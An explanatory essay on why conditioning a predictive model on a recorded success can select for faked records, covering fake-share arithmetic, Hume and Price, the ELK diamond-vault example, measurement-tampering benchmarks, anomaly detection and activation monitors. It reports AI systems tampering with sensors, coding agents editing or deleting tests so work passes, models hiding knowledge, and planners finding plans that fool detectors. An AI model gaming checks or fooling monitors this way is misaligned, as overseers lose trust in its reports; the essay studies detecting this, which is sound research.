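# Why asking a predictor to assume recorded success can select for faked records

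## How a record can show success that never happened

Suppose someone gives a language model a medical laboratory's log, which records that a treatment worked, and asks what happened. The treatment may have worked, but the log could also show success because a technician mixed up two blood samples, because a researcher under pressure invented the last page, or because the whole log comes from a novel. A model trained on many logs should give each of these explanations some weight, and how much depends on how often treatments of that kind work. If they hardly ever do, the most likely explanation for a recorded cure may be one in which every patient stayed ill.

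This matters to anyone who wants to tell such a model to assume a good outcome and then read off how it came about. AI safety researchers have considered doing this, for instance to obtain the text of a research paper that nobody has written yet.

A *predictor* is a model trained only to estimate which observations are likely, given other observations. A familiar example is a language model that has just finished pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Other predictors work on video or sensor readings. A predictor's information about the world always comes from *records*, such as documents, video frames or logged scores. The *recording process* is everything between an event and its record, including cameras, authors, editors, web scraping and filters.

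*Conditioning* means telling a predictor to take some observation as given. A prompt does this by fixing the opening words of a text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can also do it, as can the cruder method of generating many samples and keeping only those that fit. In each case the aim is to rule out every possibility that does not match the observation and scale up the rest in proportion. This does not favour good outcomes over bad ones. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post of July 2022, gives the example of conditioning on somebody having a lot of paperclips. The result is a person who bought them at a shop, since that is the ordinary way to get them.

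### From the record back to its cause

Events cause records, but a predictor that has only the record must infer the events from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of buried treasure in Toronto. If we know that people will dig it up tomorrow, it was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. Learning of the discovery changes what we should believe about yesterday, even though the discovery did not put the treasure there.

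The cause a predictor infers depends on what else it has learned. In another of the paper's examples, a model is given evidence that Evan Hubinger, the first author, has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has learned little about Hubinger, it might infer that he wanted to go home to family, but if it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead. Base rates also matter. If a chess game is strong enough, the same moves most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly from a machine by 2022.

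Training scores the predictor only on the record, so the predictor also needs to model the recording process. A model that understood a room perfectly but knew nothing about the camera filming it would mispredict the footage whenever the lens fogged up or somebody hung a coat over it. Since almost anything nearby might affect the camera later, a good predictor also needs some understanding of the world outside the frame. For a language model, Hubinger and colleagues treat the "camera" as the entire process that puts data about the world on the internet, then scrapes and filters it into training text.

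A predictor of laboratory logs has to learn how technicians write, what they leave out and how often they get things wrong. We should expect a good predictor to predict some false records, because the logs it learned from include mistakes and made-up entries, and a model that treated every entry as accurate would predict those logs less well.

None of this requires the model to calculate probabilities explicitly. Replying to a reader of the paper's forum version, Hubinger and colleagues called backward inference a "conceptual handle" for thinking about predictors and said they did not expect to find it literally implemented inside one. The argument below therefore concerns what an accurate predictor would output. A weak model may underestimate or overestimate the chance that a record is faked.

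### Conditioning on a record is not conditioning on a fact

Someone using a predictor can have it assume that the log shows the treatment worked, but not that the treatment actually worked, though the two assumptions sound nearly the same. Hubinger and colleagues call the first an *observation conditional*, meaning a condition on what the records show rather than on what is true. Adding "this log is accurate" to the prompt does not get around the limit, because that sentence is just another part of the record. The same goes for a date or web address attached to a document, which someone could have forged or mislabelled.

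Write S for the event that the treatment really succeeded, R for the event that the record shows success, and x for whatever the predictor produces next. Then

$$P(x \mid R) = P(S \mid R)\,P(x \mid R, S) + P(\text{no } S \mid R)\,P(x \mid R, \text{no } S)$$

The output is a mixture of worlds of *genuine success*, where the good outcome happened and the record reports it correctly, and worlds where the record is *faked*. Here, "faked" covers tampering, fabrication, fiction and honest mistakes, so it doesn't require any intent to deceive. The weight on the faked worlds is the *fake share*, P(no S | R), which is the probability that the record is faked given that it shows success.

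Suppose the fake share is 30 percent and a user asks for the next page of the notebook, with the recipe for the drug. Three samples in ten will continue the notebook of a laboratory whose drug did not work, and they may read just as well as the other seven. If the user instead asks for the single most likely explanation, the answer switches abruptly from "the drug worked" to "the drug did not work" when the fake share passes 50 percent.

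Conditioning on an observation can still be a good substitute for conditioning on the fact itself when only a tiny share of such observations are fake. People rely on thermometers and bank statements this way every day.

### The odds of a fake

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the size of the fake share. Applied to failure and to success it yields

$$P(\text{no } S \mid R) = \frac{P(\text{no } S)\,P(R \mid \text{no } S)}{P(R)}, \qquad P(S \mid R) = \frac{P(S)\,P(R \mid S)}{P(R)}$$

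Divide the left equation by the right one. The term P(R), which is how often records show success overall, cancels, and what remains is

$$\frac{\text{faked}}{\text{genuine}} = \frac{P(\text{no } S) \times P(R \mid \text{no } S)}{P(S) \times P(R \mid S)}$$

If these odds come to some number k, the fake share is k/(1 + k).

Suppose every real success gets into the log, so that P(R | S) is 1, and one failed treatment in a thousand is also logged as a success. For a million treatments with a success rate of 1 in 10, the log will contain 100,000 genuine successes and 900 faked ones. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, it will contain 1,000 genuine successes and 999 faked ones. At 1 in a million, it will contain one genuine success and about 1,000 faked ones.

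| Chance of real success | Faked to genuine, with 1 failure in 1,000 logged as a success | Fake share | Fake share if the faking rate is always a hundredth of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.009 to 1 | about 1% | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | about 50% | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 | about 99.9% | about 1% |

Between the rows, the number of fakes rises only from 900 to 1,000, while most of the real successes disappear. The log is accurate by any ordinary standard, since it misreports only one failure in a thousand, yet an entry showing success in the bottom row is almost worthless. The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, where most of the positive results can be false even though the test is good.

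In the last column, the fake share stays the same because the faking rate drops along with the success rate, from 1 in 1,000 at the top to 1 in 100,000 and then 1 in 100 million. If success becomes a hundred times rarer and faking only ten times rarer, the odds of a fake still go up tenfold. The argument that most recorded successes are fake when success is rare therefore requires P(R | no S) to fall more slowly than P(S), or not to fall at all.

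The premise is plausible for some records. A clerk who ticks the wrong box, for example, does so about as often for a hopeless disease as for a mild one. The premise clearly fails for other records, and philosophers were arguing in the eighteenth century about which records belong in each group.

### Hume's rule and Price's lottery

In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that testimony should persuade someone that a miracle took place only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. He also held that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported event is, and cited a Roman proverb that some stories would be unbelievable even if Cato, a man famous for honesty, told them.

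Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who had prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). Price took Hume to be comparing the improbability of the event with the improbability that the testimony is false, and thought the comparison absurd. Newspapers regularly report uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets. Suppose a newspaper gets such stories right two times in three and prints nine of them. A reader who rejected all nine because each event is rarer than a newspaper error would reject six true ones. Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) reprints Hume's essay and Price's reply and works through the probabilities.

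Price's best example was the lottery. The odds against any particular number are enormous before the draw, yet people believe the result as soon as they read it in the newspaper. An example with figures that are not Price's shows why they are right to. A lottery has a million numbers, and the newspaper prints the wrong one 1 time in 100. In 100 million draws, a given number, say 417,206, comes up about 100 times, and the newspaper reports it correctly about 99 times. The newspaper also makes about a million errors, and if these are spread evenly over all the wrong numbers, about one of them will be 417,206. With 99 true reports of the number for every false one, a reader who sees it in print can be 99 percent confident that it was drawn, and the million-to-one odds against it do not reduce that confidence.

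Now suppose that every error the newspaper makes names 417,206, perhaps because the typesetter holds that ticket. There are still about 99 true reports of that number, but there are now about a million false ones, so the chance that such a report is true falls to about 1 in 10,000. The lottery and the newspaper's overall error rate have not changed. Even if only one error in 10,000 names that number, true and false reports are about equally common.

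The honest lottery is the last column of the table. Doubling the count of numbers halves the chance that 417,206 comes up, and it also halves the chance that an error lands on it. Earman compares this with drawing a ball from an urn that holds one white ball and the rest black. A witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten says the ball was white. If the urn holds one white ball and one black, the report is 90 percent credible. If it holds one white ball in a thousand, the report's credibility falls to 1 in 112. The same witness's report of a lottery number would stay 90 percent credible however many numbers there were. Because the urn has only two colours, every mistake about a black ball produces a false report of white, however rare white is.

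Price missed this difference. He claimed that when an honest witness who errs one time in ten reports that a black ball was drawn from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, the odds are nine to one that the report is true. But if the witness mistakes white for black one time in ten, the formula gives a probability of 1 in 12. Price was right about lotteries, but Hume's idea that testimony weakens as events get rarer holds for the balls.

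Earman thinks the most defensible reading of the rule is that testimony establishes a miracle only if it makes the miracle more probable than not, which he considers true but says very little. Others are less harsh, and Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, describes both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument as still highly controversial. The arithmetic does not depend on which reading of Hume is correct.

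A laboratory log with detailed measurements works like one that records only "worked" or "did not work" if the user's condition is just that the log shows success. That condition covers every false log that shows success, so the formula uses their combined probability, even if each one is extremely improbable.

A record of an improbable event can still be credible, depending on how often a false record would contain exactly that result compared with a true one. Price made a mistake about the balls, but he understood that motives affect this comparison. He observed that people would at once believe a report that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely. He also imagined a group of people who have bet on a particular number. If someone who knows of the bet announces that number, the group will doubt it, even if the messenger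 has no money at stake. They will believe a stranger who has never heard of the bet and so would have no reason to name that number unless it had come up.

People usually want a record to show that the treatment worked, the company made a profit, or the experiment replicated. When the truth is otherwise, errors and inventions therefore report success more often than other outcomes. Rarity can make this worse, since a cure for an untreatable disease brings more fame than another headache remedy. Price made a similar point about marvels, which tempt people to deceive "in order to draw attention and excite wonder". But a spectacular claim also gives rivals a reason to check it, and checking can remove fakes from the record before a predictor learns from them. Which effect is stronger varies from one kind of record to another.

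### How the argument reached AI safety

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem to AI safety in its present form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Its running example is a camera in a diamond vault. They considered a system that predicts what its sensors will show and then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would work by interfering with the sensors. The predictor would in some sense "know" this, because it correctly predicted the misleading footage, but the footage would not show the interference. They called this *latent knowledge* and asked how to train a model to report it.

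In 2022, several forum posts shifted the question from choosing actions to conditioning language models. Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* proposed giving the model a description of a researcher whose proofs had all been confirmed by human experts and machine checkers. It acknowledged that this prompt might select a world in which the researcher had manipulated the checkers. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, published that September, applied the odds form of Bayes' rule to the same concern, with a hidden AI faking the record.

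Hubinger and colleagues brought this work together in January 2023, but disagreed with the 2021 report about what to do next. They agreed that anyone who uses a predictor to choose actions directly would probably need some access to its latent knowledge. But predictors have uses besides planning, and they asked whether people could get safe and valuable work out of one without that access, by carefully choosing which observations to condition on.

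## A camera in a vault: real diamond or faked picture

In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues describe the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards one diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system runs it.

A predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault took those actions. People rate how safe the diamond looks in samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage gets a high rating, and the vault carries it out.

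Some of these plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but a good thief can beat them, so the owner needs plans that are long strings of commands nobody can follow. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post about the report, describes the worry that a plan will put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The thief can then take the real diamond.

### Why the search finds the screen

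A perfect predictor would output footage of a diamond on a pedestal both for a plan that traps the thief and for a plan that raises the screen, because the camera would record that in both cases. The rating model receives only the footage, so it gives both plans the same rating. No later step compares them on anything else, so which one the planner returns depends on how many plans of each kind there are and how easily the search reaches them.

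Suppose the planner can choose among a million plans, of which 1,000 raise the screen (these figures are invented). Against a clumsy thief, another 100,000 plans keep the diamond safe, so a planner that picks at random among the plans with good footage will raise the screen about 1 percent of the time. Against an expert thief, only 10 plans keep the diamond safe, but the same 1,000 plans still raise the screen, so the planner raises it 99 percent of the time. The calculation is the same as in the laboratory log example, with plans in place of treatments.

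A planner that searches for the highest-rated plan can choose the screen even when such plans are rare, if the picture looks slightly better than the real stone. This differs from sampling under a condition, where the rarity of such plans makes them less likely to be chosen. More cameras would make the trick harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want the diamond's safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the vault's AI could find ways around them.

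### What the predictor represents but does not show

The predictor has to get the footage right even when a screen covers the lens. If the thief switches off the lights, the room goes dark but the picture on the screen stays bright. To predict this, the predictor needs some internal representation of the screen, which is its latent knowledge.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with a simplified predictor that works as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends on some of the others. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the planned actions, calculates probabilities for the rest, and outputs only those for the later footage. If a screen explains that footage, some variable inside the network must represent the screen. But the predictor correctly outputs a video of a diamond, because a frame that revealed the screen would not match what the camera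 records. Training the predictor on more footage therefore does not push it towards showing what happened.

Real neural networks are messier than this, as the report acknowledges. A weak predictor might have learned only that the next frame usually looks like the last one. It would then have no latent knowledge of the screen for any method to extract.

If the predictor's computation contains this knowledge, the owner wants to ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues imagine a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor that shares its internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. A "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if the owner didn't understand how it tampered with the camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of finding a way to train a reporter to report honestly what the predictor represents.

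The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is blatant, and people can label every answer with confidence. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds where the diamond is according to the predictor's internal variables and puts that into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and the actions and works out what a person would conclude from them.

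With a well-made screen in front of the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". They agree on the easy cases, so they get identical training scores. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. A human simulator is useless for conditioning on the diamond being there, because its "yes" depends only on what the record would lead a person to believe.

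*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this worry as a theorem. The theorem applies to training methods that score a system only on its behaviour and treat systems that perform equally well in training as equally good. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, such a method may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will be a simulator.

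The theorem shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but it gives no probability of failure, so it is narrower than the title suggests. Among systems with equal scores, actual training tends to find the simpler ones first, and translating might turn out to be simpler than simulating a person. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide the feedback. The theorem's assumptions would not cover a method that did this.

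Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to influence which solution a model learns without looking inside it. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, and later prompt the model with a description of a better evaluator than any it was trained on. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and was rewarded partly for agreeing with the user. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9 percent of wrong answers. When it was trained with evaluator descriptions and then prompted with a description of a strict evaluator, it accepted 21.6 percent on average, though three of the nine training runs barely improved. Even a perfect result would not settle the question for the vault, because the model might have learned only to simulate a stricter evaluator.

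### The measurement tampering benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the vault problem on language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The detection techniques never see the true answer in training. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the true answer is also positive and a *fake positive* if it is negative.

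The examples come in two sets. In the *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth, as they would in cases simple enough for people to check. The *untrusted* set has harder examples, some with unlabeled tampering. The table gives the share of fakes among examples whose measurements are all positive.

| Dataset | Fact in question | Measurements | How a fake arises | Approximate fake share in untrusted training data |
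|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a "Diamond" object still in a Python list? | The list's highest shine, its highest hardness and its printout | Code leaves a decoy or rewrites the functions that do the measuring | 20% |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | The AI in the story plans to deceive the auditor | 45% |
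| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions on the list trigger similar rewrites | 9% |
| Function correctness | Is a short program correct? | Its results on 5 to 10 test cases | The program passes every test but fails on other inputs | 11% |

These shares result from how Roger and colleagues built the datasets and do not estimate how common tampering is in practice. The researchers wrote the tampering code for the first dataset by hand and had GPT-4 write the stories for the second, so no AI system was trying to fool the detectors.

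For each dataset, they fine-tuned a language model with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They scored each detection technique by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One simple baseline was a model fine-tuned only on the trusted set, in the hope that what it learned would carry over. The other was the measurement predictor itself, which might be more confident about real positives than fake ones. The upper bound was a detector trained on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

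Most of the more advanced techniques use a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text) as input. *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. *Dirtiness probing* trains one to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. The hope is that fakes will differ more from the trusted positives than real ones do. *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the direction in the activations that tracks whether all the measurements are positive, so that the probe has to use other information. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model but leaves out the combined measurement on untrusted positives, so that the model is never trained to connect signs of tampering with a positive overall result.

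### How a detector catches one fake

In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the protector's code rewrites the shine function to always return 5, the value for a diamond. It also makes the vault's printout always show a diamond, and puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the vault's list of items. The robber's code then removes the last item, the diamond. All three measurements come out positive, although only the rock is left.

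In a real positive that looks similar, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, so the robber takes the glass when removing the last item. The diamond stays, and the measurements are positive because of it.

The probe for evidence of tampering learns from botched fakes and never sees a labelled example of a complete one. In some untrusted examples, the code rewrites the shine function but leaves the printout alone, so after the theft the vault measures as shiny but the printout lists no diamond. This contradiction shows that something interfered with the measurements, even if nobody checks where the diamond is. The probe learns which activations go with such interference. When later applied to a complete fake, it can find the same signs even though the measurements all agree. The glass example contains no such interference, so it should look closer to the trusted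 examples.

On the diamond dataset, this probe scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These three and concept erasure all beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the techniques came to the ceiling. They write in their results section that none came close, but in their discussion that some almost matched it.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the evidence probe did best but stayed far below the near-perfect ceiling. Dirtiness probing and concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Ordinary probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. On text properties, the evidence probe clearly beat the baselines but again fell short of the ceiling. No technique beat the baselines on function correctness.

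The failure on programs fits the explanation of why the evidence probe works. A botched attempt to fool the cameras produces conflicting measurements, but a program that fails one test and passes another is usually just wrong, so a conflict between tests is not a sign of tampering. Roger and colleagues also point out that a model could predict each test result separately, by checking the lines of code that the test runs, without representing whether the whole program is correct. In that case, there would be no latent knowledge to find.

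The 0.93 on diamonds also calls for caution. When the researchers replaced the Python keywords with random letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests the models relied more on patterns in the data than on understanding the code. The scored examples also left out awkward cases in which the diamond was safe but somebody had tampered anyway.

### Asking whether the diamond appears for the normal reason

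The evidence probe must be trained on examples of botched tampering, and a capable system might not leave any. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a method that would need only untampered examples.

Researchers would start with a set of situations in which the diamond really stayed in the vault. In all of them, the predictor outputs a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the same diamond from frame to frame and from every camera angle. Researchers would look for an explanation of that pattern in the predictor's internal workings. For example, the predictor might model light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays put. When the predicted footage for a new plan also shows a diamond, they would test whether the same explanation accounts for that footage.

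Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video. The footage does not change, but the old explanation for it no longer holds, because the diamond's atoms have moved. The footage now looks the same because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way. The center argues that even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test, and that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. If so, nobody would have to define theft for the detector.

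But real protection can also work in new ways. Suppose the thief knocks the diamond off its pedestal, and a robot arm that never moved in the training examples catches it and puts it back. The diamond is safe, but it appears on camera for a different reason than it did in those examples. A strict detector would reject the plan, but loosening the detector might let the swapped copy through. This matters most when success is rare, because a rare success is likely to come about in a way the examples do not cover.

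One response uses the fact that tampering tends to be fragile. If half the steps of an honest plan fail, the cameras will probably all show that the diamond is gone. If half the steps of a tampering plan fail, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. A detector could therefore look for plans whose partial failure would produce conflicting pictures. Roger and colleagues discuss this idea but concede that it fails when someone else is tampering. A plan that protects every camera from a thief's interference would also produce conflicting pictures if half of it failed.

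A more basic objection is that nobody has a working version of the proposal. It needs a precise definition of an explanation and a practical way of finding one inside a large network. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought there was a good chance that finding one would prove impossible. Even with an explanation, checking whether it applies to a new case might take too much computation, a problem ARC discusses in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still regards finding explanations as the main bottleneck, and ARC has recently spent little time on how to use them to train against particular causes, such as tampering.

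Researchers can test a simpler version now by looking for unusual activations without explaining them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes models trained to answer correctly when a prompt named one group of characters and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named another. The researchers fitted detectors to normal activations from easy questions answered correctly, then tested whether the detectors flagged the faulty rule on hard questions.

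The best detectors reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition, subtraction and multiplication for both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a text, the average detector scored about 0.5 on both models, no better than chance, although the models had clearly learned the two ways of answering. Detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable model. An earlier version of the task had used one name for each kind of behaviour, and adding more names made most of the tasks harder. Johnston and colleagues say this supports their suspicion that the detectors had partly been recognising the names.

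### Reading internal states since 2025

The best recent data on tampering come from coding agents, AI systems that write a program, run tests on it and revise it. Such an agent can pass by editing the tests, a real-world counterpart to the screen in the vault. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They prompted it to take shortcuts, in one version by telling it to get a passing result "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, it took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of attempts.

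Their monitor uses activations the model already computes while writing the code, combined with simple features of the finished files. On new problems, it reached an average AUROC of 0.997 and took 8 milliseconds. Part of the gain came from also labelling failed shortcuts as shortcuts. An agent that deletes one test and then fails another has still tampered, but a monitor trained only on successful cheats would learn to classify that attempt as innocent.

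Jiang and colleagues also used a version of the monitor during training, to penalise the agent whenever it appeared to cheat. This is a tougher test than a fixed dataset, since the agent could learn to avoid detection instead of to stop cheating. Without the penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the passing solutions were cheats. With a strong penalty, the share fell to between 1 and 5 percent, the agent kept producing honest, correct solutions, and the monitor stayed accurate as the agent changed. These percentages are close to a measured fake share, which is the portion of runs with a recorded pass that got there by a shortcut.

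This problem was easier than the vault because the monitor could learn from labelled examples. It had more than 26,000 examples of shortcuts, labelled by another language model that compared the original tests with the final ones. Anyone who reads the files carefully can also see that a test is missing. The owner of the vault has no such labels, because the plans that matter are the ones people cannot follow. HACKTRACE is good evidence that models represent their own tampering in a form that a simple classifier can detect, but it does not show that a classifier trained on tampering people can recognise would also catch tampering they cannot.

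Other work suggests the same, with similar gaps. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of cheating often appear in a model's activations earlier than in its final output, though the experiments covered one benchmark and a few model families. *MechELK* (2026) reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where a language model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of using a separate decoder to interpret its activations.

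Sometimes there are better ways to get at hidden knowledge than reading activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. In one case, a model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the researchers got the best results by writing the opening words of an answer and letting the model continue. The continuation revealed the secret, so they did not have to look inside the model. This works for a language model that can put what it knows into words, but a predictor that outputs only video has no sentence to continue, so its owner would still need a reporter.

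As of late 2026, researchers can detect tampering very accurately when they have labelled examples of the same general kind. Without labels, results range from near perfect to no better than chance, depending on the task. No method is known to produce an honest reporter for cases that people cannot judge.

### What a working reporter would buy

With an honest reporter, the owner of the vault could reject every plan for which the reporter answers that the diamond is gone. Under the remaining plans, the diamond is still in the vault, or at least the predictor's best estimate places it there. The user of the laboratory log could likewise generate many logs that show a cure and keep those for which the reporter answers that the patients recovered. Even at a success rate of one in a million, a user with an honest reporter and an accurate predictor would find a real cure after checking roughly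 a thousand such logs.

An honest reporter will still pass on the predictor's own mistakes, such as wrongly representing the diamond as safe. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are also true once a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth, but a predictor that has seen little of the relevant science may not meet those conditions.

An imperfect detector helps less than its score suggests when success is rare. Suppose a detector flags 994 of every 1,000 fakes and gives the other 6 the same score as genuine successes. Its AUROC is 0.997, the same as HACKTRACE's. If the user keeps everything it doesn't flag, then at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 the fake share drops from 50 percent to about 0.6 percent. At a success rate of one in a million, the detector cuts the number of fakes per genuine success from 1,000 to 6, so the fake share is still about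 86 percent.

A planner makes those six more of a problem. Someone who samples records will meet undetected fakes only as often as they occur, but a planner keeps searching until it finds a plan that passes both the camera and the detector. Hardly any honest plans work against an expert thief, so most of the plans that pass may use screens that the detector cannot recognise.

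## Asking a language model for a paper that solves a hard problem

Faking a success in a document is easier than faking the camera's view of the diamond, which requires somebody to put a screen in front of the camera. An author only has to write that the success happened, and authors often do this without intending to deceive anyone.

Suppose a user gives a pre-trained language model the first page of a paper titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and hopes the model will write the rest. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and the user knows of no solution. The page lists several well-known researchers who endorse the paper's solution. A good predictor will write whatever tends to follow a page like this, which depends on who writes such pages.

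### Who writes such a page

Most pages that claim to solve a hard problem probably come from authors who overclaim. Some call a loose framework a solution, and others are selling something. A good predictor would continue such a page with confident definitions, a list of components and a call for further research, but skip the step that makes the problem hard.

An honest author can also be wrong, along with everyone who endorsed the paper. The continuation would then read much better, with careful definitions and a long proof, but the proof would contain an error. The user would have little chance of finding it, because the predictor would be imitating mistakes that expert reviewers missed.

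The page may also be a joke or part of a story. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would work equally well as a serious prompt or as an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish. If the page is a parody, the endorsements should get sillier as the text goes on. If it comes from a novel, the scene will probably end before the equations, because the novelist does not know them.

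Someone may have written the page as a prompt for a language model. The most likely continuation is then more of the prompt, such as instructions about length or a second question. Another AI may also have written the page, in which case the predictor should output what that AI would write next, which could be filler or real mathematics.

Finally, the page may be genuine. This is the only case in which the right continuation contains a solution, and the predictor still has to work it out. If it can't, it will write its best imitation of a solution, so a low share of fakes is not enough to get the user a working paper.

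The table uses invented figures to compare these explanations. Suppose that for every genuine solution, there are 10,000 other documents that claim to contain one. An AI could have written any of them, so the table has no separate row for AI authors.

| Explanation | Documents that claim a solution | Of these, documents that list expert endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming author | 8,000 | 80 |
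| Honest error | 1,000 | 50 |
| Parody or fiction | 800 | 200 |
| Prompt | 200 | 100 |
| Genuine solution | 1 | 1 |

The endorsements reduce the odds of a fake from 10,000 to 1 down to 430 to 1. They rule out 99 percent of the overclaimers, who cannot get experts to sign, but a novelist or a prompt writer can simply invent endorsements, so fiction is now the leading explanation. By adding an impressive detail, the user has made a fake less likely but has also changed what kind of fake the predictor is likely to write.

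The predictor writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the document it is continuing, so no single explanation of the document has to be fixed at the start. An opening paragraph may fit an overclaimer and a real discoverer equally well. If the second paragraph then contains a joke, parody becomes much more likely, and the rest of the document will probably be parody too. Two runs from the same opening can therefore produce different kinds of document.

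Genuine success may also be more likely than the table assumes. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor shown unusually good alignment research might infer a world in which the whole field is further along, where a solution would be less surprising. The chance that history went that way sets a minimum probability for genuine success, which limits how unlikely the other explanations can be before the predictor favors this one.

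### What a company's announcement selects for

A 2022 forum discussion raised the same question about a company's announcement. A commenter asked whether a user could condition on worlds where something is true, separately from worlds where everyone who writes about it wrongly believes it. The post's author answered that the conditions could be observations of the world other than text. The commenter replied that some of the proposed observations, such as newspaper articles and forum posts, still only reflected what people believed. If "BigCo" announces that it has solved alignment, it may have done so or made a mistake that nobody has noticed. The commenter expected such mistaken worlds to contaminate the results, especially if an early deceptive AI could cause the mistake.

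The commenter was right that the announcement selects for belief. This matters more when the company could easily be wrong without finding out. A construction firm that announces it has finished a bridge is rarely mistaken, because everybody can see whether the bridge is there. But a company could announce an alignment solution years before the situation that would reveal a flaw in it. False announcements could then be common compared with true ones, even if every company is honest.

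*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* overlooks this distinction in one example. A prompt says that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the impact. According to the post, the model would simulate a world in which this was true, and a powerful model would work out how society had changed and when the broadcast took place. But a good predictor should write fiction, because novelists and screenwriters have produced many such broadcasts, whereas somebody would have to publish a real excerpt after the impact.

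A reader of that post objected that it blurred the difference between conditioning on a feature of the model's internal picture of the world and giving the model a prompt that describes the feature. The author replied that the post meant prompting. Conditioning on the internal feature would avoid the asteroid novel, but it requires access to the predictor's latent knowledge, and getting that access is the unsolved problem from the vault.

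### Prompts and machine authors

The more unlikely an observation is, the easier it is to explain as something a person typed into a model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor could reach this conclusion because its training data will probably contain examples of prompts and their outputs. Fine-tuning the model on the condition does not remove the problem, because the user still has to ask the fine-tuned model a question, and it could respond by predicting a longer version of that question.

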